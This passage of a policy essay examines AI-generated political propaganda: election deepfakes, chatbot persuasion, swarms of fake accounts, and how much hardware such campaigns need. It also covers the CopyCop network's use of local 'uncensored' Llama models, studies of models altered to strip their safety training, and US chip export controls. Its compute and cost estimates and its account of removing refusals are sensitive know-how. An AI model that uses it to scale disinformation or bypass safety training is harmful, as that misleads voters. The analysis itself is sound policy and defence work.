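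The best-known American case was a phone message in January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice. Its maker said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had not driven two major falsehoods late in the campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about the government's response to hurricanes. But another researcher thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility. *Don’t Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concluded that the large effects many people had predicted for 2024 did not happen.

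AI was much more visible in the American midterm elections of November 2026. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026) put average spending at about $470,000 per advertisement by early October. Most of that presumably paid for showing the advertisements, since making one with AI costs far less. Later that month, Walker (2026) reported a higher total in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* and said that most of the advertisements came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in fictional scenes.

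Republicans lost heavily, and James Talarico, a Democrat who was among the candidates most often shown in deepfakes, won his Senate race in Texas. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) also reported that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use the technology. The election results are weak evidence about the advertisements' effect, because Talarico might have won by more without them. No controlled study of that effect seems to have appeared yet. The advertisements were also open campaign material, which is mostly different from covert operations with fake accounts.

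### Demand and distribution

The main objection to worrying about AI propaganda is that misinformation is limited by demand rather than supply. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, point out that false stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user sees very few of them. A small group, often strong partisans who distrust institutions, consumes most of them. These people can already find as much as they want, and more supply does not give anyone else more time or interest.

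The same argument applies to better-written falsehoods, which most people would also never see. Simon, Altay and Mercier add that AI can improve reliable news too. They estimate that, because people see so much more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance towards misinformation. A propagandist with personalised messages still has to pay to reach the right people, and AI text does not reduce that expense. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend studying why people want misinformation instead of concentrating on how others produce it.

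Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter fits this account. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the Internet Research Agency's content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The 2026 persuasion experiments also fit. Hackenburg and colleagues note that pieces of content differ far more in how many people they reach than in how much they persuade each person.

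The objection has limits. Simon, Altay and Mercier relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies and acknowledged that the effects might be worse elsewhere. Their estimate also covers misleading content, whereas an influence operation can use accurate articles to make a minority opinion look popular. Good text can also sometimes win an audience. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to write articles under the names of seven invented journalists. According to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), they tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. This gave the operatives readers they would otherwise have had to find themselves.

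*Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives other grounds for disputing the emphasis on cost and distribution. It found that whether content caught on depended heavily on its social context. It also found that political consultants and other creators often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because they wanted to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. Penalties may therefore restrain domestic campaigners, but they would matter much less to a foreign agency.

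### Conversations, swarms and distrust

In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the possibility that chatbots might befriend large numbers of people and then mislead them, considering it speculative. Experiments since then have made it harder to dismiss. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes one in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Hackenburg and colleagues say that covert operations now reportedly use AI for two-way conversations, although Google had found no live example by September 2026.

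Even a very persuasive chatbot can only change the opinions of people who talk to it. Suppose a propagandist's accounts contact a million people, and 1 per cent of them stay for a long conversation that moves their opinions by 13 points. The average shift across the million is 0.13 points, which might fall to 0.02 after ten months. If the earlier trend held, a model trained with ten times as much computation would add about 1.6 points per conversation. The propagandist could gain as much by getting 1.12 per cent of people to stay instead of 1 per cent. Limits on training would therefore matter less than whatever determines how many people answer a stranger's message.

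Swarms might change that by building an audience of their own. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities, coordinate while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. They expect such accounts to join communities and create a false impression of agreement. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so they would treat a thousand accounts controlled by one person as a thousand independent judgments.

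Repetition could make AI-written propaganda more persuasive, because people tend to find a claim more believable after seeing it several times. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* considers how AI could vary the wording of a repeated message. Experiments that test a single article would miss any added effect from seeing many versions.

Schroeder and colleagues present most of these harms as possibilities. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies their definition to Africa, says nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are widely used. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network already copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. If this works, people will encounter the propaganda in chatbots' answers.

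Propaganda might also do harm without persuading anyone of a particular falsehood. Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts fear voters will begin to doubt what is real. Schroeder and colleagues add that some operators may welcome exposure, because news of a fake campaign spreads suspicion of genuine accounts. Simon, Altay and Mercier reply that politicians dismissed authentic evidence as fake long before generative AI, and that their success in doing so depends more on partisanship and existing trust than on technology. Hardware controls would do little about this problem, since the models that people already have are good enough to justify suspicion.

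### Measures on platforms and provenance

If attention and distribution are the main constraints, defences should make it harder for fake accounts to find an audience and easier for readers to check what they see. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look continuously for accounts whose behaviour is too closely coordinated to be independent, with outside audits to prevent misuse. Such detectors would not have to decide whether a post was true or whether a machine wrote it. The proposal is plausible, but its supporters offer no trial showing that it works against swarms, and they expect attackers to learn to imitate real grassroots movements.

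Account removals coincided with the failure of the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, though the campaign might have failed anyway. Exposure did not stop the group behind DC Weekly, which quickly created similar sites under other names.

The best experimental evidence supports correcting specific falsehoods. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* describes two experiments in which 1,223 participants read a misleading article written by AI. Warning people beforehand that AI can be unreliable lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. A correction afterwards reduced that influence, and a warning and a correction together eliminated it. A platform could show a correction to accounts that had viewed the original post, but the experiments did not test whether people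 would read one in an ordinary feed.

The evidence for labels is weaker. The misleading article influenced participants equally whether they thought a person or a machine had written it, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Software also can't reliably supply missing labels. When Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center tested popular chatbots in 2026, most failed to recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, including their own.

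Provenance records, which show where a file came from, may be more useful for confirming that something is genuine, such as a real recording that a politician calls fake. They help little with short written posts, so platforms have to rely mainly on evidence about the accounts that spread them.

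## How much hardware a propaganda campaign needs

The third premise is that propagandists depend on scarce hardware. To run a model, a computer needs enough memory to hold it and enough speed to write the text in time. Simple arithmetic gives a fair estimate of both. One gaming computer is enough for short posts and articles, but personal conversations with very large numbers of people could take thousands.

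### Memory

A computer has to keep the whole model in fast memory to write at a useful speed. The space needed is:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers usually publish parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB of memory. The most expensive MacBook Pro has 128 GB, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), and the best gaming cards have 24 or 32 GB.

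Quantization shrinks a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. In a simple version, the software divides the parameters into small groups, finds the range of each group, and rounds every parameter to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced values. If a group runs from -0.8 to 0.7, those values are 0.1 apart, and a parameter of 0.234 becomes 0.2. The rounding makes the parameters slightly inaccurate, but this usually has little effect on the model's answers.

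| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | A machine that could hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | A gaming computer with a 24 GB card |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | A laptop with 64 GB, or two 24 GB cards |

Real files are somewhat bigger, because they also record the range of each group and keep the most sensitive parameters at higher precision. Migdał (2026), in *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, tested compressed versions of a model Alibaba released in August 2026. The 4-bit file, which was 17 GB or about five bits per parameter, did as well as the full 55 GB model on a test of programming tasks. The 1-bit file was 6.2 GB, but its answers to difficult science questions were about as good as random guesses, and letting it reason for longer made them worse. Neither test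 measures how well a model writes propaganda, but a model that can still write working programs after compression can presumably still write tweets.

A model also needs memory for its cache, a record of the text so far that grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI allowed 6.6 GB for a cache of about 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for other software. On those assumptions, a 24 GB card can run a model with about 27 billion parameters, and a 32 GB card can run one with about 40 billion. A cache of 20,000 tokens would take 15 GB, leaving room for only a much smaller model. Newer designs seem to need less memory for the cache, since Migdał had room for about 64,000 tokens beside the 17 GB file on a 24 GB card. A propagandist writing tweets needs only a tiny fraction of that many tokens.

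### A million short posts

A propagandist who wants a million posts of 50 tokens each needs 50 million tokens. One computer generating 50 tokens a second would take a million seconds, or about 12 days. A gaming card that draws 450 watts would use about 125 kilowatt-hours in that time, which would cost $25 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Fifty tokens a second is a reasonable speed for a good gaming card. To produce each token, the card must read the model's parameters from its memory. Nvidia's RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 GB a second, so with a 17 GB model it can write at most 59 tokens a second. With a 4 GB model the limit is about 250 tokens a second, and at that speed the million posts would take just over two days. The card can also work on several posts at once, because it can use each reading of the parameters for all of them.

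Laptops are slower. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) ran the 17 GB version on a MacBook Pro and a small Nvidia desktop machine. He asked for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, and the model took 21 minutes to write about 25,500 tokens, roughly 20 a second. At that speed the million posts would take 29 days. But about 22,300 of those tokens were reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. If every post needed the same proportion of reasoning, even the faster machine would take three months. Short posts hardly need reasoning, though, and the user can reduce it or turn it off.

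Discarded drafts also add time. In the earlier cost example, only half of the drafts were usable, so the machine would need 23 days to write two million. A person who reviews 50 drafts an hour would need 40,000 hours to read them, about 20 years of full-time work. A propagandist who keeps human reviewers will therefore run short of staff long before chips. The five people in the local-election example might want 10,000 comments, which one of their two computers could write in under three hours.

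Even the largest known efforts would need little equipment. Musser cited an estimate that Chinese officials fabricate 448 million comments a year. At 50 tokens a comment, 15 gaming computers running all year could write that many. If the 8,913 known articles from the French agency LKM averaged 1,000 tokens, one of these computers could have written them all in about two days, though a small model might have done worse than Claude in some of the agency's languages.

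### Conversations with a million people

Hardware matters more when every reader gets a different text and expects an immediate reply. A model that holds one conversation with each of a million people, and writes ten replies of 250 tokens in each, produces 2.5 billion tokens, or 50 times as much text as the million posts. The method that made a small Llama model as persuasive as an older GPT-4o needs at least 12 drafts of each reply, so the model would have to generate at least 12 times as much text. A propagandist might also want to talk to the same people every day, since the effect of a single conversation fades.

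The table assumes 50 tokens a second on each machine and one reply at a time.

| Task | Tokens | Time on one machine | Machines needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million short posts | 50 million | 12 days | 1 |
| One conversation with each of a million people | 2.5 billion | 1.6 years | 20 |
| The same, with 12 drafts of each reply | 30 billion | 19 years | 232 |
| A conversation with each person every day for 30 days | 75 billion | 48 years | 579 |
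| The same, with 12 drafts of each reply | 900 billion | 571 years | 6,944 |

These totals are for work spread evenly over day and night. People are more likely to chat in the evening, and if the peak were three times the average, daily conversations with single drafts would need about 1,700 machines instead of 579. If each machine worked on several replies at once, all these numbers would fall, perhaps by a large factor. The reduction would be smaller for conversations than for posts because each open conversation needs its own cache, and a card holding a 17 GB model has only a few gigabytes left. The figures also exclude the second model that chooses among the drafts.

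Seven thousand gaming cards at $2,500 each would cost over $17 million. A state that spends a billion dollars a year on influence operations could pay for them, but a small firm could not, and a supplier would notice the order. Before needing the cards, the propagandist would have to find a million people willing to talk. If 1 per cent of people answer, that means contacting 100 million from accounts that platforms have not closed. Hardware is therefore probably not the tightest constraint on such a campaign.

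Mass-produced video needs a lot of hardware for the same reason. If a gaming card takes ten minutes to make one short clip, a million different clips would take 19 years on one card, or a month on about 230. But one clip can reach millions of viewers, so most campaigns don't need a million clips. A shortage of chips would mainly hinder someone who wanted a personalised video for every voter.

An operator with such plans could rent capacity instead of buying it. Artificial Analysis' *오픈 웨이트 모델 비교* ("comparison of open-weight models"), a ranking from November 2026, lists 18 companies that offer Kimi K3.1 Pro, the most capable open-weight model. But renting would again involve a company that can check its customers, and rented capacity may become scarcer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can supply is growing three- to fourfold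 a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. Even a large developer can run out of capacity. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, stopped accepting subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. A propagandist who talks to a million people every day has much the same problem as a chatbot company, and chip restrictions could make it worse.

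### GPT-4chan and CopyCop

The first well-known case of someone flooding a forum with posts from a home-made model came before ChatGPT. Yannic Kilcher, the researcher whose 4chan experiment Goldstein and colleagues described, built GPT-4chan in 2022. He fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on more than three years of posts from 4chan's politics board. By the memory rule, GPT-4chan needs 12 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 3 GB at 4 bits, so a gaming card of the time could run it.

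The bots posted about 30,000 messages on the board within days. Users became suspicious because one poster, apparently in the Seychelles, was active around the clock and often sent empty replies. They were reacting more to this behaviour than to the bot's prose. Kilcher was not trying to persuade anyone, and 4chan lets people post without an account, which removes the main obstacle on other networks. The case shows that one person could already produce that much passable text in 2022, but gives little evidence of what it would achieve elsewhere.

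CopyCop is a serious influence operation, and the best-documented one that probably runs its own models. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, counts more than 300 websites that this Russian network set up in the first months of 2025. Most pose as local news outlets in countries such as the United States, France and Germany. Recorded Future attributes the sites to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Researchers at Clemson University had earlier connected Dougan with DC Weekly, the site that used an OpenAI model to rewrite news. His newer sites apparently do the same without a Western provider.

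Dougan told French television that he did not rely on commercial services, and the broadcast showed a script of his that used Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines. A website linked to him had a login page for a similar program. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama, one altered to refuse fewer requests. He also said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train models on. The Washington Post and the US Treasury reported that the GRU had paid for his servers.

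Recorded Future names two likely candidates, both altered versions of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. This identification is less certain than the rest because it depends partly on which altered versions were most popular and partly on the training cutoff date in the model's output, which is often wrong. If it is correct, each copy needed about 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter or 16 GB at 16 bits, so an operation with money from a military intelligence agency was using a model that would run on an ordinary laptop.

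Using a local model lowered the quality of the network's articles. Some went online with messages from the model stating that it could not visit websites or that the text it had received was unclear. The operators also struggled to get output in JSON, a standard format that publishing software can read. Recorded Future thinks that removing a model's refusals may make it worse at following instructions. The choice of a local model therefore probably led to mistakes that exposed the network, and a better model would have made fewer of them.

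But these articles were mostly filler. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's invented stories or attracted any mention on social media. The other 29 republished rewritten news, which made them look established until the operators needed them. People probably prepared the stories that mattered, including deepfakes and interviews with fake whistleblowers, and friendly influencers then spread them. Recorded Future judged that these stories regularly attracted real readers on several networks. A shortage of AI chips would not have affected the people who prepared the stories or the influencers who spread them.

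The closest parallel from 2026 is the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi. Its operators may also have run local models, but OpenAI's account does not show how much hardware they had. Both cases involve organisations with state connections, which hardware controls would have to stop if account bans do not.

### How far home computers trail the best models

Models that run on a gaming card are less capable than the leading ones. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the two groups on four measures and reported how long ago the leading models had reached the level of those that run on a gaming card.

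The delay was a little over seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 6.3 months on an index that combines several tests. It was longest, at 12.4 months, on LM Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. Of the four measures, LM Arena is the closest to a test of persuasive writing, though people may prefer an answer that does not change their minds. Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the real delay may be somewhat longer.

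Open-weight models of any size are closer to the leading models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its studies, gives an average delay of about three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. The delay was longer for hacking skills, at six to seven months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was at a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka counted only publicly available closed models, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

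These figures can mislead readers about what home computers can run, because the best open-weight models are very large. The table combines the memory rule with Artificial Analysis's scores from November 2026, which come from nine demanding tests, mostly of technical and office work.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 46 |
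| Hy4 | Tencent | 774 billion | 387 GB | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 552 billion | 276 GB | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z AI | 753 billion | 377 GB | 32 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 20 |

Only the last one fits on a gaming card. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need at least 18 data-centre chips with 80 GB each. It uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, which makes it faster, but it must keep all of them in memory. Stronger compression does not solve the problem. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8*, a guide to running Alibaba's models, lists the smallest version of Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter model at 397 GB, more than the combined memory of three of the largest MacBooks.

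How far Qwen3.8 27B trails depends heavily on the test. The Next Web's *Alibaba's new small model runs on a laptop* reported that in August the model beat Claude Opus 4.8, a leading model less than three months old, on a test of multi-step tasks. On the harder November tests, it scored less than half of what Kimi did. The later result suggests that the gap is widest on long, difficult tasks, which matter more for running an automated campaign than for writing posts.

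The models people can run at home also improve without new hardware. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the best open model for a 128 GB MacBook Pro scored 10 on an earlier version of the same index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. The second score belongs to a model with many of its weights compressed to around two bits, which may have reduced its ability. Even so, people who already owned the laptop could get a far better model by downloading it.

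For propaganda, whether a model is good enough matters more than how far it trails the best models. The 2023 pause letter used GPT-4 as its limit. In Epoch AI's data, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1,275 points on LM Arena, and a year later Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, scored 1,286. By then, a gaming card could run a model whose answers people liked about as much as GPT-4's.

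### Why nobody can recall a released model

A company that offers a model through an API can quickly withdraw it. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can't do this, because the model runs without any contact with its developer. The company can change the licence or delete the download page, but neither affects the copies people already have.

Hugging Face, the site that hosted GPT-4chan, disabled downloads of the model after criticism from researchers. By then people had downloaded it more than a thousand times, and any of them could pass it on.

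Popular models have far more copies. *China Focus* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-weight language models. One user or automated system may download the same file many times, so the number of surviving copies is much lower. But if only one download in a thousand left a lasting copy, there would still be 10 million.

People also alter the copies, which makes them harder to recognise. A hosting site can spot an exact duplicate by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, but quantizing or fine-tuning the model changes the fingerprint. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 collections of open models that users had altered to weaken their safety training and then reshared. In its tests, which included requests for election disinformation, unaltered models complied with 19.2 per cent of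 unsafe requests on average, and the altered ones with far more. A developer's safety training therefore stops only people who do not look for an altered version.

Model weights do not wear out, but the information in them goes out of date. A model from 2026 will have no information about the candidates of 2030 unless someone supplies it. CopyCop's operators do this by giving the model a current news article to rewrite. Operators can also copy the weights to a new computer when the old one breaks. Only limits on ordinary computers could make the weights harder to use, and most of the 2023 proposals deliberately excluded those computers.

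### What a limit on training could delay

A limit on training could still slow the arrival of better open-weight models, because Moonshot, Tencent and DeepSeek need large numbers of chips to build theirs. It would eventually affect small models too, because developers often train them on the output of large ones, a technique called distillation. In Epoch AI's data, for example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 per cent on a test of graduate-level science in September 2024. DeepSeek then trained a Qwen model of the same size on answers from R1, its much larger reasoning model, and in January 2025 that version scored 62 per cent without needing more memory. Without R1, the improvement would probably have come later.

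How long a hardware limit would delay propagandists depends on which developers it covers. Suppose the leading developers need a year to build a model that can run thousands of persuasive conversations for weeks without supervision, and an equally good model that runs on gaming cards follows nine months later. Propagandists could then run one at home after 21 months. If a limit halved every developer's rate of progress, they would wait 42 months. If it covered only the leading closed developers, the others would keep working at their old speed and narrow the gap, so much of the 21-month delay would disappear.

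The best argument for seeking this delay is that a government can allow a release later but can never undo one. While a new ability exists only on providers' servers, the providers can see how people misuse it, refuse the worst requests and warn the platforms. The present delay gives defenders roughly six to twelve months to learn from this before the ability can run on a gaming card. Another nine months could postpone a model's arrival until after an election. For example, a model due in July, before a November vote, would arrive the following April.

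The argument for restricting hardware is strongest for abilities that no downloadable model yet has, such as running a large network of fake people who stay consistent for months. It is also stronger if providers actually monitor how their models are used and platforms make use of the delay. It does not apply to short posts, because people have already downloaded models that can write them, and experiments on single messages found that making models even larger added little persuasiveness.

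More efficient methods also shorten the delay. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, about 67 times as many as Gemma 2, which matched GPT-4 a year later. A rule that banned only training runs larger than GPT-4's would probably have allowed Gemma 2. Moonshot said, according to Xinhua, that it made its computing 250 per cent more efficient while short of hardware. The figure is the company's own, but Moonshot has a clear incentive to economise, and a limit on chips would strengthen that incentive. To keep the delay from shrinking, a government would have to lower its limit as methods improved, and each reduction would bring more developers under the rule.

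Slower progress in training would delay better models for everyone, not only propagandists. For propaganda alone, the delay seems worthwhile only if the models it holds back would make large-scale conversation much more effective. Campaigns that rely on such conversation also need hundreds or thousands of machines, so tighter control of data-centre chips would hinder them too. Neither measure would have much effect on an operator like CopyCop, which uses a small model and a stock of invented stories.

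## Whether governments can enforce limits on AI hardware

The fourth premise of the argument is that governments can enforce limits on AI hardware. They would need to do so both to delay better models by limiting training and to keep data-centre chips from people who want to run thousands of conversations at once. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips since October 2022, and its experience suggests that whether governments can enforce such limits depends largely on how many chips a buyer needs.

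### Why chips are easier to control than software

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues made the fullest case for governing AI through its hardware. They argue that chips are easier to control than software because they are physical and come from a small number of suppliers. Software is hard to restrict because anyone can copy it. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. But only one person at a time can use a chip's full computing power, and whoever holds the chip can shut others out, if necessary by unplugging it.

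Officials can also measure a chip's speed, memory and rate of data exchange with other chips more precisely than anyone can measure an engineer's talent. This lets a government define exactly which chips a rule covers and estimate from a data centre's equipment how large a model its owner could train. Large data centres are also hard to overlook. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.

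They also identified several ways control could fail. A data centre might be underground or inside another industrial site, although nobody was known to have hidden an AI supercomputer this way. Finding the building would not reveal which models run there, because most data centres mix AI with other work. Developers might learn to train a model across many sites with weaker chips. Rival chip industries abroad and more efficient training could also weaken the controls.

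The most important limit of hardware controls against propaganda is that some models need little computing power. Sastry and colleagues warned that small specialised models can be dangerous. They also advised governments to use hardware controls only for risks that justify acting before harm occurs. Someone who designed a pathogen with AI might kill people before anyone could respond, which is a reason to restrict the tools in advance. The case for restricting hardware in advance is weaker for propaganda, because a platform can close fake accounts and publish corrections while a campaign is still running.

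### The stated purposes of the measures

The table lists the main measures and proposals since 2022, with the purpose that their makers gave.

| Measure | What it does | Stated purpose | Is misinformation among the purposes? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, from October 2022 | Require a licence to ship advanced chips to China and some other countries | Keep the chips from China's military and weapons programmes, and from use in human rights abuses | No | In force, after many changes |
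| US executive order on AI, October 2023 | Made developers report very large training runs | Protect national security, the economy and public health | The introduction mentions disinformation, but the remedy is labelling | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Places extra duties on developers of models that took a very large amount of computation to train | Reduce "systemic risks" | Yes | In force |
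| US licence rule for China, January 2026 | Allows sales of some advanced chips under conditions | Strengthen the American technology industry while protecting national security | No | In force |
| Chip Security Act, a US bill | Would require location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips | Detect smuggling | No | Part of the planned defence bill, but not yet law |
| Plan A, a private proposal | Would register AI chips in the United States and China | Let each country check that the other is keeping an agreement on AI | No | A proposal only |

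The EU law is the only one that connects a computing threshold with false content. The American measures are mostly about China. When the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 3 December 2026, its chairman, Tim Scott, opened by saying that nothing was more important than national security. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, spoke of keeping American AI from the Chinese military (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). These controls could still reduce propaganda, but nobody designed them to do so.

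### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office in the US Department of Commerce that handles export licences, announced the first controls in October 2022. They applied to chips that exceeded limits on both calculation speed and data exchange speed. Nvidia soon designed the A800 for China. It calculated as fast as the A100, which the rule covered, but exchanged data a third more slowly, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence.

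The bureau took a year to close the gap. In October 2023 it dropped the limit on data exchange and began to rely mainly on a chip's "total processing performance", which is the number of operations the chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the values it works on. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, which was enough to bring it under the controls. The A800 scored more than that. The bureau also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, partly to stop buyers from sending chips on to China.

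The policy changed direction several times in 2025. In January the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries, and the Trump administration scrapped it in May, two days before companies had to comply. In April officials began requiring a licence for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China after the 2023 change, and in July they said they would grant those licences. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200.

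The formal rule followed in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export the H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips to China and Macau. Shipments from third countries still face a presumption of refusal, as the law firm Covington explains in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

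ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a guide from another law firm, sets out conditions for a licence. The seller must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders. The total processing performance of its exports under the rule may not exceed half that of its shipments to American customers. A seller that shipped 200,000 H200s to American customers, for example, could export up to 100,000. The seller must also describe how the final recipient checks its own customers to prevent unauthorised people from using the chips over the internet.

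That last condition resembles the customer checks that Egan and Heim proposed for American cloud companies, but under this rule a data centre in China would do the checking. The rule also excludes military and military-intelligence users, which would presumably stop a Chinese counterpart of the GRU, the Russian agency that supported CopyCop, from buying the chips. But an advertising firm that ran fake accounts might well qualify. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the under secretary in charge of the rule said that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". That aim gives officials no reason to ask what text a customer's model produces.

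Few of these chips seem to have reached China under the new rule. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026) reports that Beijing, which wants companies to buy Chinese chips, has put up obstacles of its own. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, although it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

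The controls probably constrain large Chinese developers such as Moonshot, although high demand also contributed to Moonshot's shortage of computing capacity in July. Nobody knows how much smaller the company's three-month gap behind the leading closed models would have been without the controls. After four years of controls, people can still download strong new models.

### How many chips get through

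In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range is a sign that the government knew little about where the chips were.

Criminal cases provide firmer figures but cover only what investigators found. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes four cases that American prosecutors filed between November 2025 and October 2026 against eleven people, two of whom have pleaded guilty. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts five cases, and Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* describes the arrest of a company owner in California. The Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026) reports that the Justice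 Department charged three people in March 2026 over American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion. Some of these reports may cover the same shipments, so adding up the amounts could count some shipments twice.

If each chip cost $40,000, the $974 million in the four cases would have bought about 24,000 chips. The true number is probably lower, because the sum also covers the servers that hold the chips. Even 24,000 is far below the think tank's middle estimate for 2024 alone, which suggests prosecutors have found only a minority of the smuggled chips. Huang told senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that his company had obeyed the rules (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

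Enforcement can also be slow. Commerce began examining Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, in 2024 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales*, 2026). *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in May 2025 officials asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia stopped supplying the company the next month. Nvidia says it never received a formal warning. The Department of Justice and Commerce publicly confirmed their investigation on 17 November 2026 (Department of Justice, 2026). About a week later, Commerce put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List, an export blacklist (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Megaspeed*, 2026). Huang told House members that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. The investigation continues.

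Buyers can also avoid export controls by using chips remotely. Scott told the hearing about reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips over the internet, housed in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Commerce has said it will require licences for advanced-chip shipments to five countries, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. The AI Overwatch Act, one of three export bills before Congress, also targets remote use.

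How much this leakage matters depends on the size of the project. Suppose smugglers deliver 5,000 chips a year. A developer that needs 100,000 chips to train a leading model would have to wait 20 years to get them this way. Someone who wants to run one copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest of the open models compared earlier, needs 18 chips, little more than a day's supply. A control that stops most smuggling could therefore hold back the developer without affecting someone running a single copy. A campaign that talks to a million people every day would need a number of chips between these two, while a propagandist who only wants to write short posts does not need smuggled chips at all.

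### Legal thresholds for training

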